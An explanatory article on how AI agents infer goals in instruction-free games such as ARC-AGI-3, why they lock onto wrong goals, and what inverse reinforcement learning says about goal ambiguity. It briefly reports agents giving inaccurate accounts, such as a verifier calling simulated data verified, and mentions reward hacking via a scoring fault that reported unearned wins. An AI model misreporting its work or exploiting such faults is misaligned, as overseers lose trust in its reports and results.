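# Goal acquisition in AI agents: how agents lock onto a wrong goal in a new environment and fail to recover

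## Agents that must work out their own goal

Goal acquisition is the process by which an AI agent comes to pursue a particular outcome. Most AI agents get their goal from a person's written instructions, such as to fix a bug or book a flight. Others start in an unfamiliar environment with a few controls and no stated goal, and have to work out the goal from what happens when they act. Such an agent needs a goal hypothesis, which is a guess about what counts as success, and it can easily pick a wrong one. It sometimes drops the wrong hypothesis within a few moves, but it can also keep acting on it until the session ends.

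Since March 2026, the main test of whether agents can work out their own goal has been ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. The ARC Prize Foundation, a nonprofit that François Chollet and Mike Knoop founded in 2024, developed the games. The 2025 preview of *ARC-AGI-3* already listed "Goal Acquisition" among the five abilities the games were meant to measure.

### One small game

In a hypothetical game, the player uses four arrow keys to move a blue square around a board of coloured cells, with no explanation of the controls, rules or goal. The board has a white tile in one corner, a grey bar across a corridor, a red frame behind the bar, and scattered yellow dots. Stepping on the white tile removes the bar, and the level ends when the blue square enters the red frame. Touching a dot makes it vanish but has no other effect.

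The agent is whatever plays the game, and the environment is everything it acts on. At each turn the agent receives an observation (here, the picture of the board) and responds with an action (an arrow key). The environment changes in response and returns a new observation, and the cycle repeats. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI that studies learning by trial and error, an agent is just a function from observations to actions. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026), a glossary for people who build agents, notes that the word has since widened. With language models, the text-producing systems behind chatbots, "agent" now usually means the model plus all the software that lets it act.

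Reward is a number that scores how well the agent is doing. The obvious choice for the small game is a sparse reward, which is 1 when the level ends and 0 on every other turn. A dense reward might add a little for each step towards the frame. An agent that chased the dots would then discover its mistake quickly, because its reward would not rise as it should. With the sparse reward, it would get 0 on every turn before the level ends, whether it chased the dots or walked the right way.

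An agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto writes it as π(s, a), the probability that the agent takes action a in state s, and describes learning as adjusting the policy with experience to collect more reward over time. A language-model agent's policy depends only partly on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. It also depends on the prompt, the tools and what the agent can remember from earlier turns.

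### Where the goal comes from

A person can state the goal. An agent told to "get the blue square into the red frame" still has to work out how the bar opens, but not what the goal is. People who test agents usually insist that the goal be stated. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* advises test designers to put everything the grader will check into the task description, so that no agent fails because the task is ambiguous.

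Training can also give an agent a goal that nobody wrote down. A training program runs the agent through many games, scores each run and adjusts the agent's weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. If the red frame sat in the top right corner of every training board, the agent might learn to head for the frame or for the corner, and the difference would show only on a board with the frame somewhere else. Researchers call it goal misgeneralisation when a trained agent competently pursues, in new conditions, a goal that matched the intended one only during training.

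In the remaining case, the agent must infer the goal itself. Its weights stay fixed and it isn't told the goal, so it has to form hypotheses from the board, such as "clear the dots", "reach the frame" or "stand on the white tile", and find out which is right while playing.

Real agents get their goals from a mix of these sources. A language model told to win a game has a stated goal with almost no content, and much of what it fills in comes from its training. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Gregory Kamradt, the foundation's president, says that in early failures, models mistook a new game for Battleships or Pac-Man and could not let go of that idea. This is an interview remark rather than a measured rate, but the mistake is plausible, since a board scattered with yellow dots could easily be taken for Pac-Man.

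### Four things an agent can get wrong

An agent's goal, world model, subgoals and plan are different things. The world model is the agent's account of what the objects are and what each action does to them. A subgoal is a state worth reaching only because it helps with the goal, and a plan is the sequence of actions that should lead to the goal. An agent can be wrong about any one of these and right about the rest.

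Suppose the agent sets out to clear every dot. Its goal is wrong, so it will never finish the level, even if it understands the tile and the bar perfectly and wastes no steps. Another agent aims for the red frame, but its world model is wrong. It treats the white tile as a trap and walks around it, so the bar stays shut. A third agent has already opened the corridor but goes back to press the tile again, pursuing a subgoal that no longer serves any purpose. An agent that makes none of these mistakes can still plan a route that runs into a wall, which is a planning error and usually the easiest to fix.

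An agent walking towards a dot may have the wrong goal, or it may sensibly be checking what dots do, and an observer may not be able to tell which. Play exposes a wrong belief about the world more readily than a wrong goal. An agent that is wrong about the white tile only has to step on it once to see the bar disappear. An agent that wrongly aims to collect dots gets no such surprise, because the dots vanish exactly as its world model predicts.

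### The format of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 games designed to make the player infer the goal. *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize, 2026) describes the games as having "no instructions, no rules, and no stated goals". ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), gives the fullest description. The player sees a grid of up to 64×64 cells in 16 colours and has at most seven kinds of move: five keys, an undo, and a click on a chosen cell. Nothing on the board changes between turns, so quick reflexes give no advantage.

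In ARC Prize's *Game Schema*, each game lists the available actions but does not explain them. The same numbered action might move something left in one game and select an option in another, according to ARC Prize's interface documentation. Along with each new picture, the interface returns the number of levels completed, the number needed to win, and whether the game is unfinished, won or lost. ARC Prize specifies that only a reset works after a loss.

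The agent gets no other direct feedback about success, and for most of a game this feedback amounts to an unchanging level count. It must infer everything else about the goal from how the board looks and responds. The goals themselves are ordinary. In the public game ft09, the player must match a pattern on the screen, and in vc33 the player must shift volume between objects until their levels meet preset heights, as ARC Prize described them after the preview. The designers barred letters, numbers, recognisable pictures and colour conventions such as green for "go". They allowed only what they call core knowledge: that objects persist and collide, that shapes have an inside and an outside, that things fall or bounce, and that some objects pursue aims of their own.

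Levels come in a fixed order, with six to ten in each public game, and later levels combine what earlier ones taught. The first level is a deliberately easy tutorial that random play can sometimes finish. In the public game ls20, the chance of this is 1 in 355. For later levels, the developers ran a million random steps to check that luck alone would not get a player through. Completing a later level is therefore rare, but it is fairly reliable evidence that the agent has understood something about the game, and stronger evidence than completing the first.

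The foundation wants the games to test four abilities. Exploration means acting to get information that the game does not provide upfront. Modelling means turning observations into a world model good enough to predict what comes next. Goal-setting means identifying, without instructions, which future states are worth reaching. Planning and execution means finding a way to reach them and changing course when the game responds unexpectedly. One score covers all four, so a low score on ARC-AGI-3 is not by itself evidence that an agent had the wrong goal. The agent may have had the right goal and misread the controls, and the only way to tell is to examine its moves and written reasoning.

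### How people did

The foundation tested every candidate game on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco. Participants came for 90-minute sessions, earned around $130 plus $5 for each game they finished, and had one attempt at each game. About ten people tried each game, and it could enter the benchmark only if at least two of them finished all its levels. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper reports 486 participants, while *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize post that released the human data, reports 458.

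The headline claim that people score 100% means that some people can solve each game the first time they see it, not that a typical person solves every game. People get stuck in these games too. In the results ARC Prize published for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 plays (42%) were complete wins. All ten players finished r11l, but only two of fourteen finished bp35, and three of the ten who played ka59 never got past the first level. Some of these players may have moved on to an easier game to earn the next $5, since across all the testing the median failed attempt lasted 5.9 minutes and the median successful one 8.1.

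### How the score works

The score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number people need. For each level, let h be the human baseline and a the agent's count:

level score = (h / a)², up to a maximum of 1.15

If the baseline is 10 actions and the agent takes 10, it scores 100% for the level. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 actions it scores 1%. Only moves in the game count, so an agent can reason for as long as it likes between them without lowering its score. (The paper's formula applies the cap before squaring, which would allow 1.32, but the paper's text and ARC Prize's scoring guide both set the maximum at 1.15.) Each level is weighted by its number, so later levels count more, and unfinished levels earn nothing. An agent that completes four levels of a five-level game can score at most 66.7% for that game. The total score is the average over all games.

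The baseline has changed since the launch. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported in March that h was originally the count of the second-best of ten first-time players, and that the ceiling was 1.0. The 14 April entry in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026) replaces these with the median player's count and the higher ceiling. The foundation put the effect at about half a percentage point, which matters when scores are below 1%.

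Squaring heavily penalizes an agent that pursues a wrong goal. Suppose the baseline is 10 actions, and the agent spends 20 collecting dots before it sees its mistake and finishes in 10 more. It scores 11%, even though it recovered completely. In official tests, the foundation also stops an agent once it has used five times the human count on a level, so the agent in the 100-action example would have been stopped at 50 actions and scored zero, the same as an agent that never recovered.

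### The harness and the launch scores

To play a game, a model needs software called a harness to pass it the board, carry out its moves and control how much of the earlier turns it can still see. Anthropic points out that evaluating an agent means evaluating the harness and the model together.

For its official leaderboard at launch, the foundation kept this layer minimal, giving the models no tools and one short prompt. The prompt begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." In the rest of it, the foundation tells the model to reply with the exact action it wants to take, and explains that the game will execute the last action in the reply and that the whole reply will carry over to the next turn. According to ARC Prize, the human players got the same prompt.

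The foundation leaves out anything more elaborate because it wants to measure the model, not the ingenuity of whoever prepared it for these games. It cites a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at a few public games. With this harness, Anthropic's model Opus 4.6 went from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of the game tr87 but stayed at 0.0% on bp35. The foundation concludes that specially engineered harnesses do not carry over to unfamiliar games. The tr87 result also means that a zero in the bare set-up does not prove that the model cannot solve the game.

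The Decoder reported that on launch day, 25 March 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.37%, OpenAI's GPT 5.4 0.26%, Opus 4.6 0.25% and xAI's Grok-4.20 0.00%. The foundation's April revision of its paper puts all four between 0.10% and 0.50%. Scores this close to zero would normally cast doubt on the test, and Anthropic warns that a task is usually broken when a frontier model fails it in every one of many trials. The best evidence that these games are not broken is that at least two people finished each one from the same starting information.

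These figures come from the semi-private set, 55 unpublished games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. It uses another 55, which are fully private, for its prize competition. Comparing results across the sets is risky because the paper describes the private games as much harder than the public ones, while ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that it expects models to do better on the semi-private games than on the public ones. The harness can matter even more. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that in September 2026 the model scored 62.7% on the semi-private games when it could carry forward only its own visible notes, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserved its hidden reasoning between turns.

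## What it means to be locked onto a wrong goal

An agent is locked onto a wrong goal if it keeps acting on a false hypothesis about its goal and neither seeks nor uses evidence against that hypothesis, even though such evidence is available or easy to get.

In the game with the blue square, an agent that starts by collecting yellow dots has a wrong goal, but it isn't locked in yet, because collecting a few dots is a sensible way to find out what they do. Once all the dots are gone and the level count is still zero, the agent has evidence that its goal is wrong. An agent that then heads for the red frame has recovered from its mistake, while one that resets the level and collects the dots again in a different order is locked in.

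How easy the evidence has to be to get is a matter of judgement. With six dots on the board, the agent can refute its own hypothesis in a few dozen moves, but with four hundred it could reasonably keep collecting them for a long time. Evidence is easier to get in ARC-AGI-3 because its games are deterministic. In *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026), an agent stuck on a level gets a reminder that every attempt starts from the same state, so earlier attempts are reliable evidence of what works.

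### Evidence that agents leave unused

Failed runs often contain evidence that the agents could have used to correct their mistake. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) examines 95 failed runs by teams of language-model agents, mostly on question-answering tasks. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the record contradicted the mistake before the failure showed, but agents acted on it in only 7 of those. In 41 runs, the evidence was in an agent's input and no agent mentioned it. In another 19, an agent acknowledged the evidence but carried on. For example, one verifier noted that some distances were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

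The sample contains only failures. It leaves out any run that an agent rescued by using the evidence, so it can't show how often agents ignore evidence in general. A language model, Claude, coded the runs, and the researchers have not yet measured how far human coders would agree. The tasks came with stated goals, so most of the mistakes were false beliefs and bad decisions rather than false goals. The study does establish that the second and third conditions for lock-in often occur together when agents fail.

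*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026) examined cases in which agents came across a solution to their task but did not use it, to see whether they had a reason, such as suspecting a trap. On SWE-Bench, a set of software bugs for agents to fix, the agents' reasoning did not mention the solution in more than 96% of these cases, because they had not registered that it mattered. A second language model classified the cases, and the researchers found its evidence correct in all 50 classifications they checked.

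Other agents notice the problem but don't act on it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), an agent working out the structure of a molecule predicted a signal from six hydrogen atoms where the measured signal came from three. It noted the discrepancy but kept its proposed structure as the final answer.

An agent's failure to seek evidence is harder to spot, because the record contains no evidence that the agent overlooked. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies agents that try to discover a hidden rule by proposing examples to test. A test is compatible if it agrees with the agent's current guess and incompatible if it contradicts that guess. An agent that proposes only compatible tests may never find out where its guess fails. For the dot collector, an incompatible test would be to leave a dot on the board and walk into the red frame. Agents can also misuse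 the evidence they take in. The models in *Evaluating Inquiry Learning in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) tended to commit early to a first hypothesis and interpret new evidence as support for it. Under the definition, such an agent has not used the evidence, because it never let the evidence count against the hypothesis.

### How lock-in differs from other failures

A false goal and a false world model are closely related. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (2026) describes an ARC-AGI-3 game as a set of mechanics, each of which pairs a condition with an effect. In the small game, for example, if the blue square steps on the white tile, the grey bar disappears. Reaching the goal is also a mechanic, whose condition is the goal state and whose effect is to end the level.

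Formally, a false goal hypothesis is a false belief about one rule of the game. We treat it separately because the agent gets so little practice with this rule. Other mechanics can recur many times within a level, but the goal mechanic operates once, ending the level. This is why the dot collector can play a whole level without being surprised.

Wang and colleagues describe an agent that had the right goal but a false belief. In a simulated software company, the agent had to get the location of some code from a colleague called Alex Turner. It changed the name on its own chat account to "Alex Turner", sent its question to a different colleague, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. Two observations in the record showed the error. The agent was as stuck as one with a wrong goal, but this is not lock-in in the sense used here, because it was wrong only about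 where its message had gone and still knew what would count as success.

A bad plan is usually easier to recover from than a wrong goal, because the environment gives feedback when a move fails. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) recorded people and language-model agents playing ARC-AGI-3 and counted their failed attempts to reach a goal or subgoal they had set themselves. The models recovered from 728 of 822 such failures and the people from 916 of 1,002. These counts exclude cases where the attempt succeeded but the goal was wrong.

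Goal drift means losing a goal once held. An agent has drifted if it correctly identifies the red frame as its goal, goes to press the white tile, and then starts chasing dots. Its last fifty moves may look the same as those of an agent that pursued the dots from the start, and a reader can distinguish the two only from the earlier part of the record. A run can contain both drift and persistence in an error. Wang and colleagues found some kind of drift in 36 of their 95 runs. In 74, agents kept and reused a wrong belief or other faulty state, so at least 15 runs had both.

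Reward hacking means obtaining the signal of success without achieving what the designers intended. *Explore Before You Solve* (2026) found a fault in a local version of the ARC-AGI-3 software that caused 18 of the 25 public games to report unearned wins. An agent that exploited the fault would be right about what produces the signal, whereas a locked-in agent is wrong about this and typically gets no signal. Goal misgeneralisation differs from lock-in because the wrong goal comes from training rather than from a guess made during play.

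### ARC Prize's study of 160 replays

Much of the detailed evidence on how models get stuck in these games comes from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, published on 1 May 2026. The foundation reviewed 160 replays from the public games and the reasoning the models wrote between moves. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%.

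The foundation's staff first wrote a winning strategy for each game. They then had coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, compare the reasoning in each run with that strategy and identify where the reasoning went wrong. Then they looked for patterns across games, first within each model and then between the two models, and a person checked the findings.

The study reports three patterns but does not say how many of the 160 replays showed each one, so it is better evidence of how models fail than of how often. The foundation also obtained the two sets of reasoning differently. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard tests, and the foundation ran it again in an "analysis mode" designed to draw out more explicit descriptions of its interpretation of the situation.

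Most often, a model correctly saw what an action did but failed to work out what the action was for. In cd82, the player has to rotate a container and dip it in paint to reproduce a picture shown in the top left of the screen. By step 4, Opus 4.7 knew that one of the keys rotated the container, and by step 6 it had seen another key pour or dip the paint. It never connected the two observations, and it scored 0%. This isn't lock-in, because ARC Prize does not report any false goal that Opus was pursuing.

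In cn04, Opus formed a wrong goal. At step 23 it found the right move, which was to rotate a piece and then place it. But by step 60 it was trying to make whole shapes overlap, which the level did not require, and it mistook the top row of the screen for a sign of progress. It spent the opening of the game clicking around based on this theory and again scored 0%. This is the clearest case of a false goal among the four games that ARC Prize describes in detail, because Opus understood the move but misjudged its purpose.

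Whether Opus was locked in on cn04 depends on whether it had evidence against its theory or could easily have got some. The level count was not rising, and completing one overlap without finishing the level would have refuted the theory. ARC Prize does not say whether Opus ever completed one. It seems Opus could easily have got the evidence, which is enough to meet the definition, though it is less certain that Opus already had it. The imaginary progress display probably made matters worse, because it seemed to confirm the theory.

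In the second pattern, the models mistook an unfamiliar game for a familiar one. ARC Prize lists Tetris, Frogger, Sokoban, Breakout, Pong and several more among the games they thought they were playing. On cd82, GPT-5.5 fixed on ideas about sand and physics, and on Flood-It, a puzzle where the player tries to turn the whole board one colour. This kind of mistake can give a model a false goal as well as false rules, since a player who thinks the game is Flood-It has no reason to copy the picture in the corner.

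The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that GPT-5.5 also took ls20 for Breakout, and concludes that this assumption ended any chance of progress. It quotes the model's reasoning, "it could be more like 'Breakout'". But that wording is tentative and reads like one entry in a list of possibilities, so on its own it does not show that the model had committed to any of them.

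### Winning a level for the wrong reason

ARC Prize's third pattern is that a model completes a level without learning how the game works. The opening board of ka59 has two movable squares and two rings. Banwait (2026), in *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition*, measured the space inside each ring and found that either square fits it exactly. Opus read this layout correctly and finished the first level, where some human players got stuck, in 37 actions.

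Opus wrongly believed that clicking teleported the active character. The player can actually switch to a second character, as GPT-5.5 worked out on the same game, and such a switch could easily look like teleporting. The first level was forgiving enough for the false rule to work. The second level required matching and pushing shapes, but by then Opus's theory had become "click each target to fill it". The run never recovered and scored 2.04%.

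Opus's original error on ka59 was thus a false rule, since it was right that the targets mattered but wrong about how to fill them. It's debatable whether the rule ever became a false goal, but by the second level it had become part of Opus's idea of success, and clicking on a target seemed to Opus to be what the level required. The error is best described as a false rule that led to a partly false goal. On the second level, Opus kept clicking and the targets did not fill, which was plenty of evidence against both.

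ARC Prize puts ar25 in the same group, but the fit is loose. Opus understood by step 4 that movement in this game is mirrored, and it used that rule to clear the first level. The second level required a new idea, that the player can also move the axis of the mirror, and Opus discovered this at step 227. It then drifted into rules that did not exist, such as punching holes in things and needing a flip, and finished with 0.15%. Abandoning a correct rule is closer to drift than to lock-in, although Opus lost a rule of the game rather than the goal.

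ARC Prize says its replays show where a model "locked onto a wrong idea and couldn't let go". That wider description fits all of these runs except cd82 and perhaps ar25. Under the narrower definition, only cn04 is a reasonably clear case, and ka59 becomes one during the run.

### Settling on a wrong theory and settling on none

The foundation describes the difference between the models as one of compression, by which it means turning many observations into one short theory. Opus 4.7 confidently compressed its observations into a wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing them at all.

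GPT-5.5 was more likely than Opus to state the right idea but less likely to act on it. On ar25, it named the mirror effect, as Opus had, but kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing. It considered Tetris, Frogger, Pong and Tower of Hanoi without acting on the mirror idea. On ka59, it identified the two target outlines and the second character but never committed to a plan that used them.

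An agent like this hasn't committed to any goal, which is roughly the opposite of being locked in. Considering more alternatives, the usual remedy for lock-in, probably wouldn't help it. The two failures produce nearly the same score, which is why ARC Prize argues for reading the replays.

The comparison between the models is weaker evidence than the individual cases. GPT-5.5's reasoning comes from a mode that prompts the model to describe its interpretations, which may well lead it to list more of them, so some of its apparent indecision could come from the test. These behaviors are also not fixed traits of the models, since Banwait lists a score of 99.99 for GPT-5.5 on the public games with a different harness.

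Being undecided about the goal is also not a fault in itself. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* recorded 57 occasions when the goal of a level remained undetermined in 144 games played by people, and 83 in the games played by language-model agents. One of these agents, Schema–Claude, was as uncertain about the goal of ar25 as GPT-5.5 had been, and said outright that it did not know the goal. But it tried aligning a shape with a target and fitting a shape into a template, and used the game's responses to identify the winning condition.

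### Agents that keep changing their goal

Results from Banwait's agent, Sarbloh, suggest that lock-in is not the main reason agents fail in these games. In October 2026, Sarbloh played the 25 public games using Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with openly available weights, and cleared 143 of 183 levels. The agent keeps a short written record of its current goal, plan, hypotheses and findings. It reformulated its stated goal a median of eight times on the levels where it stalled, compared with once on the levels it cleared. If lock-in were the main reason, it would have changed its goal least on the levels where it stalled.

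Part of this difference must come from time, since a stalled level goes on for much longer than a cleared one and the comparison does not adjust for that. Banwait takes 25 actions as typical for a person on one level. An agent that restates its goal once in 25 actions is changing it at five times the rate of one that restates it eight times in 1,000. Being stuck may also cause the changes, because it is a good reason to try another goal. Still, a median of eight is hard to reconcile with the idea that an agent picks one goal and never reconsiders it.

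Banwait attributes the failure to "perceptual misinduction", a wrong belief about what an object on the board is or does, which leads the agent to waste actions. The agent can keep this belief even as it changes the goals based on it. A player of the small game might try to clear the dots, then to clear them from left to right, then to leave exactly one in each row, without ever questioning whether the dots matter.

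Wang and colleagues saw something similar in their failed runs. Agents responded to signs of trouble in 34 runs, usually by making a new plan or trying again. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the agent tried a different move but kept the belief that had got it stuck, and ended up in a new version of the same loop.

A natural test of this explanation is to correct the suspected belief and see whether the agent starts making progress. Banwait did roughly this on a difficult level of ls20. The model used up all its actions on objects that did nothing when it had only screenshots, but it cleared the level in 6 actions when given a written briefing on what each object was for and how the parts of the level fitted together. This is consistent with a deeper false belief, but the briefing also revealed most of the goal, so it is unclear whether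 the model succeeded because it saw the board correctly or because it was told what to do.

A broader comparison gives the perceptual explanation less support. Banwait ran the 25 games again with a software-generated briefing containing measurable facts about the board and guesses about what each object is for. The agent cleared 138 levels, compared with 143 without the briefing, but it needed fewer actions on the levels it cleared and its score rose from 59.4 to 63.5. Banwait treats the comparison as only suggestive because the second run was shorter and differed in other ways.

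Constant goal switching can therefore be either of two failures that look alike from outside. If the successive goals share no false assumption, the agent is failing to settle, as GPT-5.5 did on ar25. If they all rest on one false assumption that the agent could easily check and never does, the agent is locked onto that assumption rather than onto any single goal. Counting restatements cannot distinguish the two, so a researcher would have to compare the goals themselves.

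One of Banwait's examples does look like the deeper kind. In vc33, a game about shifting volume between objects, the agent declared the game unsolvable after 739 actions and then made 1,240 more. People have finished vc33, so the agent was wrong. This kind of error is unusually hard to correct, because an agent that believes a game has no solution has no reason to look for evidence of one.

### Measuring whether an agent has settled

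These judgements all depend on what agents write about their own goals, which may not reflect what drives their behaviour. Mehta and Datta (2026), in *When Agents Commit Too Soon*, examined a model's internals instead. They had Llama-3.1-70B answer 100 questions from HotpotQA, many of which require facts from more than one document. The agent worked in steps, each with a thought, an action such as a search, and the result. It attempted every question ten times, with enough randomness for the attempts to differ.

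At each step, the researchers recorded the model's hidden state, a list of 8,192 numbers that the model computes internally as it produces text. They then compared the ten attempts at a question:

similarity = average of cos(hᵢ, hⱼ) over all pairs of attempts i and j

Here hᵢ is the hidden state in attempt i, and the cosine is 1 when two states point in the same direction. High similarity means the attempts have reached similar internal states, which Mehta and Datta call representational commitment. They use "premature commitment" only for the harmful case, where an agent commits before gathering or using evidence that would have changed its course of action.

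The researchers measured the variability of behaviour mainly by how much the number of steps differed between attempts at the same question. The agent's behaviour varied less on questions where its hidden states at step 4 were more similar, with a correlation of −0.35. The correlation was −0.65 for a second model, Qwen-2.5-72B, and −0.83 at step 3 when Llama answered questions from another set, StrategyQA. Using this relationship, a simple classifier could predict fairly well from three partial attempts at a question whether the agent's behaviour on it would be stable.

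Much of the link between hidden states and stability can be explained by what the agent had read. Attempts that retrieve the same documents tend to have similar hidden states and similar behaviour, and the overlap in what the agent had read predicted stability better than the hidden states did (−0.63). Once the researchers controlled for the full text of that evidence, the hidden states predicted nothing further. The link also appeared only on the easy questions. On the hard ones, where it would be most useful to know whether an agent has settled too soon, the correlation was −0.02.

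The hidden states also did not show whether the agent was right. Average similarity was 0.903 on questions it usually answered correctly and 0.932 on those where it kept giving the same wrong answer, a difference well within chance. Mehta and Datta therefore interpret their measure as "settling, not failure", and note that they never observed an agent rejecting a correction.

They also tried to make the agent settle by telling it, after step 3, to commit to a strategy and not change course. Its behaviour became 28% less variable than with a neutral instruction of the same length, but its accuracy did not improve. The agent consistently got four questions wrong without any added instruction, and it still got all four consistently wrong when told to commit.

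A measure of this kind might show that an agent has committed to a goal, but lock-in also requires the goal to be wrong, and the agent's stability doesn't show whether it is. Someone has to know the right answer independently, which is why ARC Prize needed a winning strategy for every game to compare the replays against.

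## Why sparse feedback fits many goals at once

An agent can settle on a wrong goal even if it reasons correctly, because the evidence often fits several goals equally well. This problem, called underdetermination, arises whether the agent succeeds or fails.

Suppose the red frame is in the top right corner on the first level of the small game, and the agent happens to pick up every dot on its way there. The level ends when the agent enters the frame. This rules out "clear the dots" as the goal, because the agent picked up the last dot several moves earlier. But the win fits "enter the frame", "reach the top right corner" and "clear the dots, then enter the frame" equally well. An easy level lets the agent meet many possible goals at once, much as the first level of ka59 let Opus 4.7 win with a false rule.

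A failure is ambiguous in a different way. If the agent tries something and the level count stays at zero, it may have the wrong goal, or it may have the right goal and have carried it out badly. *Explore Before You Solve* describes how an ideal agent would weigh such evidence, using Bayes' rule:

new belief in a goal ∝ old belief × probability of the observation if that goal is right

The effect of a failure therefore depends on how likely the agent thinks it was to fail even with the right goal.

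### Three goals and a failed attempt

Suppose an agent considers three goals. It gives A, "clear the dots", a probability of 0.6, B, "enter the frame", 0.3, and C, "stand on the white tile", 0.1. It tries A and gets no reward. A could still be right, for instance if the dots have to go in a particular order. Let f be the probability that an attempt at A fails although A is the right goal. If B or C is right, the attempt is bound to fail. Then:

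P(A after one failure) = 0.6f / (0.6f + 0.3 + 0.1)

| Expected failure rate with the right goal (f) | A after one failure | B after one failure | Failures until B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.31 | 0.52 | 1 |
| 80% | 0.55 | 0.34 | 4 |
| 95% | 0.59 | 0.31 | 14 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 0.30 | never |

A starts out twice as probable as B, and each failure multiplies that ratio by f. When f is 80%, A is still slightly more probable than B after three failures (0.43 to 0.42), but less probable after the fourth. When f is 100%, the agent learns nothing from failing because it expects to fail whatever the goal is.

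All four agents in the table reason correctly from their own estimate of f. A high estimate is sensible in an unfamiliar game, where early attempts often fail because the player doesn't yet know the controls. But an agent with good reason to doubt its skill will also hold on to a wrong goal for longer. An agent with a low estimate may instead drop the right goal too soon. If A was right, the agent that expected to fail only 30% of the time has dropped it after one clumsy attempt.

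The last column of the table assumes that each attempt has its own chance of going wrong, which isn't true if the agent repeats an attempt that contains a hidden fault. Suppose the agent sees five ways to carry out A and thinks that exactly one would work if A is right, but has no idea which. The first way then has an 80% chance of failing, as before. In a deterministic game, repeating it from the same starting position must give the same result, so A stays at 0.55 however many times it fails. If the agent tries a different way each time, A loses its lead after the third failure and is ruled out after the fifth.

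An agent that mistakes repetitions for new evidence makes the opposite error. After four identical failures, it would lower its probability for A to 0.38 and switch to B, although it has learned nothing since the first failure. If A is right, the agent has abandoned the right goal because of a fault in its method that it never checked for.

### Inferring goals from behaviour

Researchers have studied the ambiguity of goals most closely in inverse reinforcement learning, where a learner watches an agent act and tries to infer its reward function, the rule that assigns a reward to each situation or move. This is closer to reading replays to find out what goal a model was pursuing than to playing an unfamiliar game, where the player has no expert to watch. But inverse reinforcement learning still shows how much about a goal can remain undetermined even with unlimited data.

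Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out which reward functions make an observed policy optimal. A reward function R qualifies if, for every action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R contains the reward for each state, P_π and P_a contain the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a, I is the identity matrix, and γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that the agent can't do better in any state by taking a different action once and then returning to its policy.

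Setting every reward to zero always satisfies this condition, because the agent gains nothing by acting differently. Many less trivial functions also satisfy it. If a player of the small game takes the shortest route to the tile and then to the frame, its moves fit a reward for entering the frame. They fit equally well if opening the bar also earns a bonus, since the player has to open it anyway. More recordings of the same route would not distinguish these two rewards. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that reward functions that produce the same behaviour also produce the same data, so no method can tell them apart from the data alone.

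Ng and Russell chose among the candidates using rules of thumb. They preferred reward functions that made the observed policy clearly better than the alternatives. They also preferred small rewards in only a few states, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) recounts. These preferences may be sensible, but they come from the researchers, not the behaviour.

Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. They call this representational ambiguity, and include in it the all-zero reward, which can explain any behaviour. Experimental ambiguity is more serious. It arises when two reward functions would lead to different behaviour in some environments, but not in the one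 where the learner is watching.

### What each kind of evidence leaves open

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what remains undetermined with unlimited data of various kinds. Much of it is potential shaping, which changes the reward for moving from state s to state s′ like this:

new reward = old reward + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

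The function Φ can give each state any value, but it must be zero where the game ends. The added terms cancel over a whole run, except for the value of the starting state. A designer could therefore reward the player for approaching the frame and penalize it for moving away without changing which route is best.

| Evidence | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| All the best moves in every state | Any change that keeps the same moves best |
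| Choices by a noisy agent that picks better moves more often | Potential shaping, and how a move's average reward divides among its possible outcomes |
| Recorded play by an optimal agent | Any change that keeps the same moves best in the states it visits, with few limits elsewhere |
| The exact total reward of every complete run | Shaping with Φ zero at the start, and rewards for moves that no run can reach |
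| Noisy comparisons between any two stretches of play | Only rewards for impossible moves |
| Noiseless comparisons between any two stretches of play | At least the scale of the rewards, and in some environments everything except their order and which are zero |

Noisy comparisons are more informative than perfect ones. Under the standard model of noise, people make more mistakes when two options are close in value, so the frequency of their mistakes shows how strongly they prefer one to the other. This inference works only if the noise model is right and each comparison is repeated many times.

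The row on complete runs comes closest to the feedback a player of ARC-AGI-3 receives. A player that could try every possible run of a level and see which ones finished it would learn all it needed to know about the goal on that level. In these games, then, the goal is ambiguous within a level because the player has seen too few runs, nearly all of which end with no feedback.

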